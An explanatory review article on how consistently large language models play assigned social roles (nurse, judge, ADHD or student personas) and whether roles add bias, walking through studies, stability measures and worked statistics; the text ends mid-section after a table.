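# Assigned social roles in large language models: how stable the responses are and whether they carry more bias

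## What does it mean to give a chatbot a social role?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and the people who build or use them often begin by giving the chatbot a social role, such as tutor, friend, nurse or economist. A social role is a position in relation to other people, with expectations about how its holder talks and behaves. The instruction that assigns the role is called a role prompt, and it can be as short as "You are a nurse."

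Role prompts let a company fit one general model to many jobs, and they let researchers use one model to stand in for many kinds of people. In both uses, the chatbot may not play the role the same way each time. The role may also make the chatbot sound more human, and it may bring stereotypes with it. In 2024 Takuya Maeda, a researcher at Western University in Canada, posed these doubts together as research questions.

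### Text in front of the question

A role prompt is extra text for the model to continue, and it doesn't change the numbers fixed during training. Anthropic's *Glossary*, written for developers who use its Claude models, describes the first stage of training as learning to predict the next word from the words before it. It uses the term "context window" for the text a model can refer back to while writing, a sort of working memory. The role prompt sits in that window ahead of the user's question, so every word of the answer depends partly on it. If the prompt is "You are a nurse" and the user asks about a headache, the model becomes more likely to ask how long the pain has lasted and less likely to list the history of aspirin.

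Developers usually put the role in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and takes priority over what the user types. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends this, gives the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", and says that even one sentence makes a difference. The practice is common. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts and found seven recurring topics, one of which was who the AI is. In prompts for single-purpose chatbots, such as a German teacher for beginners, over 40% of the text segments touched on role and identity, compared with over 25% in prompts for general products. Most of the prompts (1,107) came from one public repository of custom chatbots, so the 40% figure describes hobbyists and small developers better than large companies.

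The model does not then write down the single most probable answer. It gives every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one) a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If candidate i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

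When two candidate words have scores that differ by one point, the model picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Each word it picks is added to the text from which it predicts the next, so one unlikely word near the beginning can change the rest of an answer.

Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most likely next token, the same request often produces different answers. For its September 2025 study *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. A server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how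 many other people are using the service, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is occasionally enough to change which token is most likely. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Testers cannot lower the temperature on some commercial models. Anthropic's interface returns an error if a developer sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and Real Python, a programming site, reports the same for the company's later models. A chatbot's answer in a role is therefore only one of many it could have given, and finding out how it plays the role requires asking repeatedly.

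Even without an assigned role, a chatbot acts as a helpful assistant, because developers train it to do so after the first stage of training. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* observes that chatbots typically come with a single default persona, friendly and helpful. A persona is a described identity, which may combine a role with demographic traits, a personality or opinions. An experiment that compares a role with no role is therefore comparing the role with this default assistant. That complicates the choice of a baseline, and some researchers add a neutral role as a second comparison.

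### Whose role is it?

A chatbot playing a nurse might answer a daughter's question about her father, an elderly immigrant. An experimenter could change any of these three people. The nurse is the role the model plays. The daughter is the user, who has a role of her own. The father belongs to a group that the answer describes. Research papers use "role" and "persona" for all three, but results about one are weak evidence about the others.

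*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) distinguishes prompts that tell the model who it is ("You are a lawyer") from prompts that tell it who its audience is. *Who's Asking?* (2025) deals only with the audience. It uses posts in a Reddit forum to sort people seeking information about recovery from opioid addiction into patients, caregivers and practitioners. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) likewise gives its personas to simulated users, who then question an assistant about health, coding or finance. Readers who assume that "persona" in the title refers to the chatbot will misread the results.

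Research on fairness makes the same distinction. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines whether a chatbot treats its own users differently depending on what their names suggest about them, and contrasts this with "third-person" fairness, such as fairness toward job candidates a model evaluates. The nurse in the scene above could be equally courteous to daughters of every background and still assume that an immigrant father cannot follow a prescription, a bias that a test varying only the user would miss.

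### Professional, personal and demographic roles

The roles a model can play fall roughly into three types. Professional roles (tutor, judge, economist) come with a task and some expertise. Personal roles (friend, mother, partner) come with a relationship. Demographic roles, such as "a gay person" or "an upper-class person", name a group but supply neither a task nor a relationship. The model then has little to go on except what its training text associates with that group, so these roles seem the most likely to evoke a stereotype directly, though professional roles can too.

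Researchers choose different kinds of roles, so two experiments with the same number of roles can test quite different things. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* uses 162 roles, of which 112 are occupations and 50 are interpersonal roles from family, friendship, romance, work and school. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) also uses 162, but its list spans twelve categories and includes race, sexuality, social class, religion, ideology and health as well as professions.

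*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles people assign to chatbots outside the laboratory. It used 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. A language model picked out 8,207 interactions in which a person expressed a need and the chatbot responded, and for each one completed the sentence "AI is like [role] because [reason]". The researchers grouped the reasons by similarity into 18 clusters, then merged these by hand into ten roles.

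| Role | Share of interactions (%) | What one user described |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 36 | Suggested a film as a distraction on a bad night |
| Romantic partner | 31 | Left the user blushing at work after a photo of a burrito |
| Coach | 13 | Helped the user grow as well as offering approval |
| Guardian | a little over 5 | Warned that constant rubbing would worsen an inflammation |
| Therapist | 5.1 | Set a small "mission" for the day |
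| Artist | 5.0 | Drew a latte-art pattern and apologised for a failed first try |
| Twin | 1.9 | Already knew the user's fear of losing it |
| Soulmate | 1.8 | Affirmed its love when the user challenged it |
| Philosopher | 0.8 | Offered an idea about silent women in fiction |
| Caretaker | 0.7 | Encouraged a user with an eating disorder to eat |

Human annotators agreed with the model's choice of role in most of the cases they checked (accuracy 0.94), so the labels look sound. The shares are harder to generalise because Agarwal and colleagues chose English-language communities devoted to companionship and left out those about coding or writing assistants. About 62% of the posts came from a single forum, for users of the companion app Replika. More importantly, the roles come from how users described the chatbot afterwards, and few people type an explicit instruction such as "You are my twin."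 The table therefore lists roles that people experienced, some of which they may have requested and some of which grew out of the conversation.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use through the complete chat histories of 300 ChatGPT users. A language model classified each exchange by whether the user treated the chatbot as an advisor (ranked above the user), an assistant (below) or a companion (roughly level). Users treated ChatGPT as an advisor in 47.6% of exchanges, as an assistant in 38.1% and as a companion in 14.2%. The share of participants who treated it as a companion in a given month rose from about 40% around May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The classifier matched human labels only 72% of the time on this task, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the order of the roles. The participants were also heavy users, with at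 least 100 conversations each.

### Maeda's questions

Earlier work by Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, started from the idea that users give chatbots roles without writing any instruction. In media studies, "parasocial" describes a one-sided bond, such as a fan's with a celebrity. Maeda and Quan-Haase argued that chatbots encourage such bonds by using pronouns, affirmations and conversational conventions, and that users supply the missing context and come to treat statistical output as advice or consolation from someone.

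In *Misplaced Capabilities*, a two-page student abstract for a conference on AI and ethics, Maeda (2024) proposed experiments to find out which social roles users assign to chatbots, how consistently chatbots embody them, and whether role-specific responses contain more anthropomorphic language and more socio-cultural bias. The proposed prompt begins "You are [ROLE] based in [Country, City, etc.]" and then requests scripts, characters, profiles or ideas. Maeda planned to vary professional roles such as tutor and engineer, personal roles such as friend, tasks (editing, coaching, brainstorming), emotional cues such as a mention of struggle, and socio-cultural context such as everyday habits. Maeda also planned to sort the human-like wording in the outputs, paying special attention to cues of sympathy, reciprocity ("So what do you think?") and encouragement ("You got this!").

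The abstract proposed a research programme and reported no results. Maeda took up the question of human-like wording in a 2025 walkthrough study. The design's template assigns a role and a place in the same sentence, so if a tutor in Lagos and a friend in Toronto produce different characters, the difference could come from the role, the city or both. An experimenter would have to vary them one at a time to tell. Asking for characters also makes the model write about other people, which involves the third sense of role, from the scene with the nurse.

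### Four things to measure

Maeda's word "consistently" covers two properties that don't always occur together. *Repeat stability* is how much the answers agree when someone gives the same role and question again, verbatim or reworded. A chatbot in the role of a nurse has high repeat stability on a question about a fever if it recommends a doctor's visit in nineteen of twenty runs. *Role fidelity* is how much the answers differ from the model's usual ones in the way the role calls for. A chatbot with high role fidelity gives a ruling when told to be a judge, whereas the everyday assistant would list considerations on both sides. A chatbot that ignored its role prompt completely could still have perfect repeat stability.

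*Anthropomorphic language* is wording that suggests the system has human qualities, such as feelings, a body, a past or a relationship with the user. "I was exhausted after my own night shifts, too" is a clear example, because software doesn't work night shifts or get tired. Which wording qualifies is open to dispute, and the definition affects the results. Karnam and colleagues counted first-person pronouns as anthropomorphic, and under this broad definition 47.1% of ChatGPT's messages qualified. *Socio-cultural bias* is output that favours, disparages or stereotypes people because of their social or cultural group, such as suggesting a lower starting salary for an immigrant than for a local applicant with the same record.

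An invented example shows why stability and bias need separate measurements. A parent writes that their 16-year-old is good at maths and biology, and asks for one career to look into. A tester sends the question to a chatbot ten times about a son and ten times about a daughter. Without a role, the chatbot suggests engineering four times, nursing three times and accountancy three times for each child. The tester then adds "You are a school careers adviser" before the question and repeats the test. This time the chatbot suggests engineering all ten times for the son and nursing all ten times for the daughter.

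Ten answers form 45 pairs. Without the role, 12 pairs (27%) agree for each child; with the role, all 45 do. By that measure, the role makes the chatbot far more consistent. It also creates a gap of 100 percentage points between daughters and sons in how often the chatbot suggests nursing, where there was none before. The chatbot could still score well on fidelity to the role if it mentioned entry requirements and work placements, as a real adviser would. Different invented numbers could just as easily have shown the role removing a bias or making the answers less consistent.

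The parent sees only one answer. If that answer is "nursing" for a daughter, the parent cannot tell from it whether it came from the biased adviser, which always gives that answer, or the even-handed assistant, which gives it three times in ten.

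## Does the same role produce the same answer each time?

How consistently a chatbot answers depends partly on what counts as "the same role". A tester can resend an identical prompt, ask the same character a different question, switch from a questionnaire to a chat, or reword the role prompt. A chatbot may be consistent in one of these tests but not in another, and researchers who disagree about how consistent chatbots are have often run different tests.

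### Five runs in five formats

*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) used the same template for every role prompt, "You are a character who is [persona]", and varied nearly everything else. The 44 personas fell into four categories: happiness (happy or sad), occupation (pilot, economist, actor, nurse, CEO or sales assistant), political stance (economically left or right, combined with socially libertarian or authoritarian) and personality (all 32 combinations of five two-sided traits, such as introverted or extroverted).

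Five openly available models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.3 70B, played these characters while answering questionnaires, writing essays, writing social media posts, replying to a single chat question, and holding a short conversation in which a small second model responded to their first reply. Reusens and colleagues ran everything five times at a temperature of 0.7. They scored the questionnaires with the standard keys. For the other four formats, they used GPT-4o as an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's output. It labeled every trait, including those the role prompt had not mentioned. On 100 examples, its agreement with human labels scored 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

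To turn the labels into a measure of consistency, the researchers used Shannon entropy, which is low when answers concentrate on one label and high when they scatter. If X is the set of possible labels and P(x) is the share of answers with label x, the score is

H = − Σ P(x) log P(x) / log |X|

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of labels keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose a model plays the happy character five times and the judge labels four answers "happy" and one "sad". The score is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) / log 2, or 0.72. Five identical labels would give 0, and a split of three to two would give 0.97. The score rises steeply near the low end of the scale, so 0.72 looks like near-total disorder even though four of the five answers have the same label.

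The score makes occupations look steadier than other traits for the same amount of disagreement, because occupation has six possible labels and the other traits have two. With six labels, the same four-to-one split gives only 0.28. The score also pools answers to different questions, so a sad character who is cheerful about music and gloomy about work counts as inconsistent, even if the model repeats both answers exactly in every run.

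The most important feature of the measure is how it treats neutral answers. When the judge had little confidence in its label, Reusens and colleagues recorded the answer as neutral and spread it evenly across all the options, as though the model had guessed. With two labels, three "happy" answers and two neutral ones therefore give the same score, 0.72, as four "happy" answers and one "sad". The researchers chose this rule deliberately, because they held that a persona has to be visible to count as consistent. But the rule also makes a model look unstable when it simply doesn't express a trait. A model that never mentioned politics would score close to 1 for politics, the worst possible score, even though its behaviour never changed.

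### What the prompt assigns and what the model fills in

The answers were fairly consistent when the judge looked for the trait assigned in the prompt. Happiness was the steadiest category, followed by occupation, with personality and political stance behind. For Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were 0.07 for happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics, where lower scores mean steadier answers. Larger Llama models were steadier than smaller ones, but size was not the only factor, since Ministral 8B was less consistent than the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B.

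Of the four categories, the occupation personas are the closest to everyday social roles. The scores below show how consistent the six occupation personas were on their assigned occupation and on three things the prompt did not specify. Lower scores mean more consistent answers.

| Trait | Qwen 2.5 32B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation (assigned) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
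| Personality (left open) | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Happiness (left open) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Politics (left open) | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

In all three models, the characters' personality was steadier than their assigned occupation, and in two of the three, their happiness was too. The six-label scale makes occupation look steadier than it is, so the real gap is probably wider. A user who asks for a nurse very consistently gets a cheerful, conscientious one, even though the prompt mentioned neither trait.

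Reusens and colleagues attribute this regularity to stereotypes, such as the introverted economist of their title, and to the default persona, the character a model shows on traits that the prompt leaves open. Unless a prompt or stereotype implied otherwise, the models wrote as people who were happy, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and open to experience. Most also leaned slightly towards the economic left and social libertarianism, though this varied by model and was sometimes too weak to call consistent.

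Some instructions also did not always override the models' defaults. Models complied quite reliably when told to be sad or neurotic, but only some of the time when told to be antagonistic or careless, which accounts for much of the low consistency of the personality category. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that language models give socially desirable answers on personality tests. Developers are therefore likely to find a blunt, impatient character less repeatable than a kind one, because training makes models tend towards kindness.

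Results were also steadier in questionnaires, essays and social media posts than in chat. In the first three formats, assigned traits were significantly more consistent than unassigned ones (p < 0.001). In the two chat formats, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10 for single replies and 0.09 for conversations). Reusens and colleagues conclude that in realistic use, assigning a trait may not make it much more consistent than leaving it open, and they advise caution in deploying such characters.

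That conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but p-values of this size show only that the experiment did not detect a difference. The neutral rule also strongly affects these results. One of the chat questions asked about music preferences, and few people reveal their economic views when answering that. Conversations scored slightly better than single replies, perhaps because the judge read two answers and so had more text that might show the trait. Some of the apparent inconsistency in chat is therefore a lack of evidence about the character. Users might not mind that, but they would mind a character that expressed opposite views on different days, and the entropy score does not distinguish between the two.

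The same difficulty appeared when the researchers tried more realistic descriptions on Qwen. A data scientist who builds search engines scored 0.20 for occupation, but a human resources manager who helps foreign employees with visas scored 0.51. The judge had to place each character in one of six broad occupational classes, and a manager who helps people with paperwork could fit the social, enterprising or conventional class. The judge might therefore have given different labels to the same character.

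### When one verdict is rare

A more direct test is to ask the same question several times and count how often the result is the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* as part of BiasLens, which assigns models a role and asks them loaded questions about social groups. They put each of 32,864 questions to ten models three times, at each model's default temperature, and classified every answer as biased or unbiased. All three answers were classified the same way for 97.1% of yes/no questions, 83.2% of multiple-choice questions and 79.3% of open "why" questions.

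Yes/no answers look far steadier than open ones in these percentages, in large part because the models rarely gave a biased yes/no answer. A model that picks its answers at random, regardless of the question, but picks the unbiased one 94% of the time will usually give three matching answers.

Statisticians correct for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the observed agreement achieves. If p is the share of biased verdicts, three independent verdicts all match with probability

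chance = p³ + (1 − p)³

and the corrected score is

(observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Li and colleagues did not publish this correction, but it can be calculated from their totals. Across the ten models, 6,782 of the 109,750 yes/no results were biased (about 6%), compared with 46,260 of 109,170 for multiple-choice questions (42%) and 54,538 of 109,720 for "why" questions (50%). For yes/no questions, chance alone would produce agreement in about 83% of cases, so the corrected score is (0.971 − 0.826) / (1 − 0.826), or 0.83.

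| Question type | Three matching verdicts (%) | Biased results (%) | Matches expected by chance (%) | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 97.1 | 6 | 83 | 0.83 |
| Multiple choice | 83.2 | 42 | 27 | 0.77 |
| Open "why" | 79.3 | 50 | 25 | 0.72 |

After the correction, the three formats are much closer together, though their order is the same. All three scores are well above zero, so the models answered the questions in a largely repeatable way. For simplicity, the calculation defines chance as a single rate of biased answers across all the questions and all ten models, although the models differed widely. It also takes that rate from the final results, which Li and colleagues decided by majority over the three trials. The rates for single answers, estimated from their breakdown of split verdicts, differ by less than one percentage point.

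Some models are less stable than the averages suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave three matching yes/no verdicts 97.6% of the time, slightly above average, but its biased answers were so rare that the correction lowers its score to about 0.5. It gave at least one biased answer on roughly 3.2% of yes/no questions and three on only 0.9%, so a tester who found one biased answer and asked again would often fail to reproduce it. Mistral 7B was unstable even before correction, with matching verdicts on only 58.3% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

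Matching verdicts also don't guarantee matching answers, since two replies to a "why" question can express different prejudices and both count as biased. Conversely, some of the disagreement may come from the judging. The verdict on each "why" answer came from a vote among three calls to GPT-4o-mini. It matched human labels in 80.7% of cases, so two nearly identical answers could have received different verdicts.

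Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found the same problem with raw agreement in survey answers. They gave GPT-5-mini descriptions of 1,000 real participants in the European Social Survey, based on 31 attributes such as age, country and personal values. They then asked it to answer 15 attitude questions as each person. They asked each question three times in separate conversations, for 45,000 answers in total. All three answers were identical in 57.9% of cases, and 70.5% of pairs of answers to the same question matched.

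They also measured stability with an intraclass correlation, which allows for answers that are close but not identical. This is the variance between personas divided by the total variance, which includes the variance between repeated answers from the same persona. It is 1 if each persona always gives its own answer, and 0 if the differences between personas are no greater than those between repeats. The average was 0.825.

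Exact matches and the intraclass correlation gave conflicting results on two questions. When the personas rated their interest in politics, all three answers matched in 88.2% of cases, the highest rate for any question, but the correlation was the lowest, at 0.645. This is because GPT-5-mini gave most personas the same answer, describing 88.6% of them as "quite interested". On personal responsibility for climate change, all three answers matched in only 46.3% of cases, but the correlation was 0.947 because each persona's answers stayed close together and differed clearly from those of other personas. A researcher who reported only exact matches would have called the question about political interest more reliable, although its answers distinguish much less between personas.

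Researchers sometimes run a persona repeatedly, hoping to simulate many people of the same type. Suchecki and Florès found that the variance between repeated answers was only 12% of the variance that remained among real people after accounting for the same attributes. Repeated runs therefore give slightly different answers from one simulated person and cannot replace asking other people.

### Fifty repeats

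Three or five repeats give only a rough picture of how much one persona's answers vary. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) used fifty repeats in *Stable Personas*. In December 2025 they told seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to act as a person with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The models wrote about a working day and filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. In a fourth group of runs, the models had no persona.

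| Persona | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low ADHD | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Moderate ADHD | 18.5 | 4.0 |
| High ADHD | 29.0 | 2.6 |
| None | 14.7 | 4.5 |

The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average, and here it includes differences between models as well as between runs. The models were most alike when the prompt described an extreme. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that extreme descriptions are clearer, whereas "moderate" can be interpreted in more ways. The scale must also contribute, because scores that average 1.2 on a scale starting at 0 can't fall far below that average. The spread also depended on the model. For the moderate persona, the standard deviation was 0.8 for Claude and 4.25 for GPT OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

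*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports even smaller variation. Over 50 independent runs, simulated patients' scores on an eating disorder questionnaire typically varied by 2–4% of their average in five of six models, and by 7.7% in GPT OSS. In 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score. Without a persona, scores from the different models spanned nearly the whole scale. In both experiments, a detailed description made different models answer more alike than they did by default.

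Questionnaires about symptoms are an easy case because the prompt mostly contains the answers. If a person is described as often losing things, the model has little to invent when it answers an item about losing things. Moral judgement gives it more freedom. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave a moral questionnaire to 15 models from six families while they played assigned characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which reuses the method, one character is "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora", and the model rates each moral statement from 0 to 5 ten times in that role. The standard deviation of the ten ratings, averaged over all characters and statements, measures how much the model's answers vary when the role and the statement stay the same.

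On this measure, the most robust of the 15 models was more than ten times as robust as the least, and model family accounted for nearly all of the variation. The models varied much less in susceptibility, which is how far the characters differed from one another. The most susceptible model was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least. At least for moral questions, switching to another company's model may therefore improve repeatability more than refining the role prompt.

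### Rewording the question and the role

Outside a laboratory, prompts are rarely repeated word for word. Users phrase the same question in many ways, and two developers who both want a patient tutor will write different prompts. Models did poorly in early tests of rewording. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put 693 questions from 39 psychological questionnaires to 17 models at a temperature of zero. They changed details that should not matter, such as the order of "Yes" and "No". They also reversed the meaning of statements, which should lead a consistent model to reverse its answer.

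Most models handled a change in the order of the options but failed when statements were reversed to mean the opposite. On the reversed statements, 10 of the 15 models in this comparison did about as well as random answers, or worse. A model that agrees with everything will fail this test but pass the reordering test perfectly, even though its answers don't express an opinion.

Shu and colleagues then tested whether a persona would make the models more consistent. They gave ten models one of several descriptions, such as that of a sociable extrovert who draws energy from company. On average, every description made the models less consistent on reversed statements. Even the neutral role, "You are a normal person", had this effect, so merely adding a role prompt seems to have caused some of the decline. However, consistency rose on some questionnaires that matched the description, such as those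 on extroversion for the extrovert. When the researchers combined 35 characteristics in one prompt to try to cover every questionnaire, the answers were among the least consistent. The models were from 2023 or earlier and, apart from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had at most 13 billion parameters, so the numbers are out of date. Still, Reusens and colleagues saw a similar pattern of improvement on the relevant trait in their questionnaires and essays two years later.

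Other experiments reworded the role instead of the question, and *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) varied both. It tested five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, under 41 persona conditions, one of which had no persona. Its 48 settings combined four ways of writing the role prompt, four ways of presenting a multiple-choice question and three temperatures. The results usually changed most with the presentation of the question and least with the temperature.

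In the largest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, a persona's accuracy differed by an average of only 1.6 percentage points between any two settings. But of all the questions that a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it missed 52.8% in at least one other. The second figure is high partly because a single error in 48 settings is enough to count against a question. A model with an independent 99% chance of answering each question correctly in each setting would get only 62% of questions right in all 48 (0.99⁴⁸), so its instability score would be 38%. A more useful result is that the best and worst personas changed between settings. Someone who tested only one wording and found that "a lawyer" does better than "a biologist" might have found the opposite with another.

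*Stable Personas* seems at first to contradict this. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues wrote each ADHD persona as ordinary text, as a reordered paraphrase, and as a list of numerical ratings. The choice of persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in questionnaire scores, the wording for 0.5%, the model for 0.3%, and everything else, including differences between identical runs, for 6.8%. They interpret this as robustness to the wording of the prompt.

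The average scores for each wording suggest less stability. The moderate persona scored 21.1 with ordinary text, 19.3 with the paraphrase and 15.1 with numerical ratings, a gap of six points on a 36-point scale. For the high persona the direction reversed, and numerical ratings gave the highest score (30.1, against 28.2 for text). The statistical analysis estimated one overall shift for each wording, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The personas also ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, which makes any other influence look small as a percentage. Changing the wording could not make a low persona score like a high one, but it moved the moderate persona's score by more than a typical difference between runs.

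*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) found effects of intermediate size. The study reworded a prompt that asked models to act as participants in behavioural experiments, changing "You are participating" to "Imagine you are a person" or "You have been recruited" and rearranging the demographic details. Across four combinations of model and experiment, these changes shifted a score for agreement with established findings by up to 13.3 percentage points. In each combination, choosing a different design for the simulated participant had a larger effect, but a 13-point shift could easily change which of two models looks better.

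The kind of change in a prompt's wording seems to matter more than the mere fact of a change. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine ways of assigning the same demographic identity. Each prompt addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or placed the identity in a short interview. It also either stated the group outright, listed it as a category in a form, or implied it with a name such as Ms. Garcia. Five models then wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles, 100 for each prompt and identity.

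When OLMo 2 32B, an open model, described itself as a Hispanic person, it switched away from English in 72.2% of its texts after a direct prompt that stated the group and in 98.8% after the third-person version, but never after the interview version. All the prompts were in English and described the same identity, so a new perspective or a new cue to the person's identity can change the character itself. Lutz and colleagues also wrote a second phrasing of every prompt that kept the perspective and the type of description. This had no significant effect on vocabulary differences between groups, which suggests that synonyms are fairly harmless, though the test concerns averages across groups and individual answers may still have changed.

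### Values and personality in a new setting

*Stick to your Role!* (2024) also tested whether a character's personal values, such as how much it cares about tradition or achievement, stay stable when the role prompt is the same but the conversation changes. Models played characters in simulated conversations on different topics and then answered a standard values questionnaire. The paper used two measures of stability from psychology. Rank-order stability is high if the character who cares most about tradition in one conversation still cares most in another. Ipsative stability is high if a single character's values keep the same order of importance across conversations. The Mixtral, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Qwen families were more stable than Llama 2 and Phi.

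Later studies of personality scores appear to conflict. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that models without an assigned role gave nearly the same scores in five independent trials. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that scores varied widely on repeated measurement and changed greatly when the researchers expressed the same items in three different ways. Different models and procedures could explain some of this conflict. The two studies also partly agree, since scores in *PTCBENCH* changed when the researchers placed the model in a particular location or described an event.

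These shifts were limited in models used on their own and much larger in some systems that combine models into agents. In AutoGen, a framework for building such systems, the conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, while in CAMEL, another framework, conscientiousness and extraversion fell by about 4 to 6. Repeating a questionnaire under neutral conditions would not have revealed this difference. A company that tests its tutor or nurse character in an empty conversation may therefore overestimate how stable the character will be in a larger product.

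Responses to the same role prompt can also change over time, because companies update their models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a discussion of how psychologists should test language models, describes a case in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed similar when it was tested every two weeks for about four months, across two versions. The model's scores changed readily when a prompt assigned it a personality or a character, and the repeated tests do not show whether its scores in those roles would have stayed as stable after the update.

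## Does a repeatable answer show that the model has taken on the role?

A repeatable answer does not show that the model has taken on the role, because a chatbot that ignores its role prompt can still give the same answer every time. Answers can be stable or unstable whether or not the model has taken on the role.

Suppose a tester tells a chatbot, "You are a small-claims judge," and asks it five times whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit over a stained carpet. In that role, the chatbot should give a ruling instead of its usual list of points for each side.

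| Repeat stability | Role fidelity | Five answers from the "judge" |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Rules for the tenant every time |
| Low | High | Rules for the tenant three times and for the landlord twice |
| High | Low | Lists points for each side every time |
| Low | Low | Rules once, lists points twice and gives carpet-cleaning tips twice |

Real models come close to all four patterns. The ADHD personas that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran fifty times were both stable and faithful, since their questionnaire scores varied little and rose with the severity in the prompt. Observer ratings followed the same order, averaging at most 0.9 for the low-severity persona, 13 to 18 for the moderate and 19 to 21 for the high, depending on the wording of the prompt.

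Grok 4 Fast is closer to the unstable but responsive judge. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, the moral ratings Grok gave as different characters typically differed by 0.92 points on a scale from 0 to 5, the second-largest spread among 15 models. But when Grok rated the same statement again as the same character, the rating typically changed by 0.30 points. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 0.75 and 0.01.

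Some models were neither stable nor faithful when they wrote freely. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gave eight models personas with 26 attributes and found that three texts from one persona could differ almost as much as texts from different personas. The texts mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time but its social class only 23%. GPT-4o was an intermediate case. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025), it scored 0.81 for staying in character as a disagreeable person on a questionnaire, but only 0.47 in social media posts. The clearest examples of stable but unfaithful responses come from simulated pupils, discussed below.

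Across the 15 models in the moral study, how steady a model was had almost no correlation with how much its characters differed (r = −0.03), so a tester cannot infer one from the other. Large differences between characters do not prove fidelity to the roles either, because the answers must also change in the right direction. For example, a model that made pacifists favor war would also produce large differences.

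### Fifteen students, one set of answers

*Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025) looked for such changes in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three leading models of late 2025. Each model played 15 American school students, five from poorer families, four from middle-income families and six from richer ones. Emma, for example, lives on a farm and struggles with basic algebra, while Zoe is a prodigy who takes university mathematics. In each role, the model answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, a college admissions test, under no stress, under time pressure, and under time pressure with distractions, which made 1,260 answers per model. It also answered 16 questions about the student's preferences, such as how much financial risk they would accept.

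Suresh also compared the students' written explanations, because students might reach the same right answer through different reasoning. A small language model converted the explanation of each correct answer into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. R² is the share of the variation in these numbers that is explained by differences between the three family backgrounds. It would be 0 if the three groups had the same average numbers, and 1 if the numbers differed only between groups.

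Even groups formed at random differ a little, so Suresh used a permutation test. The test randomly shuffles the labels for student background among the explanations 999 times and measures the separation between the groups each time. The p-value is the share of arrangements that separate the texts at least as well as the true one. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a separation.

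| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, poorer students (%) | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Correct, middle-income students (%) | 100 | 100 | 95.5 |
| Correct, richer students (%) | 100 | 100 | 91.1 |
| R² for explanations | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | 0.0043 |
| p-value for explanations | 1.000 | 0.120 | below 0.001 |
| Average effect of background on preferences | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

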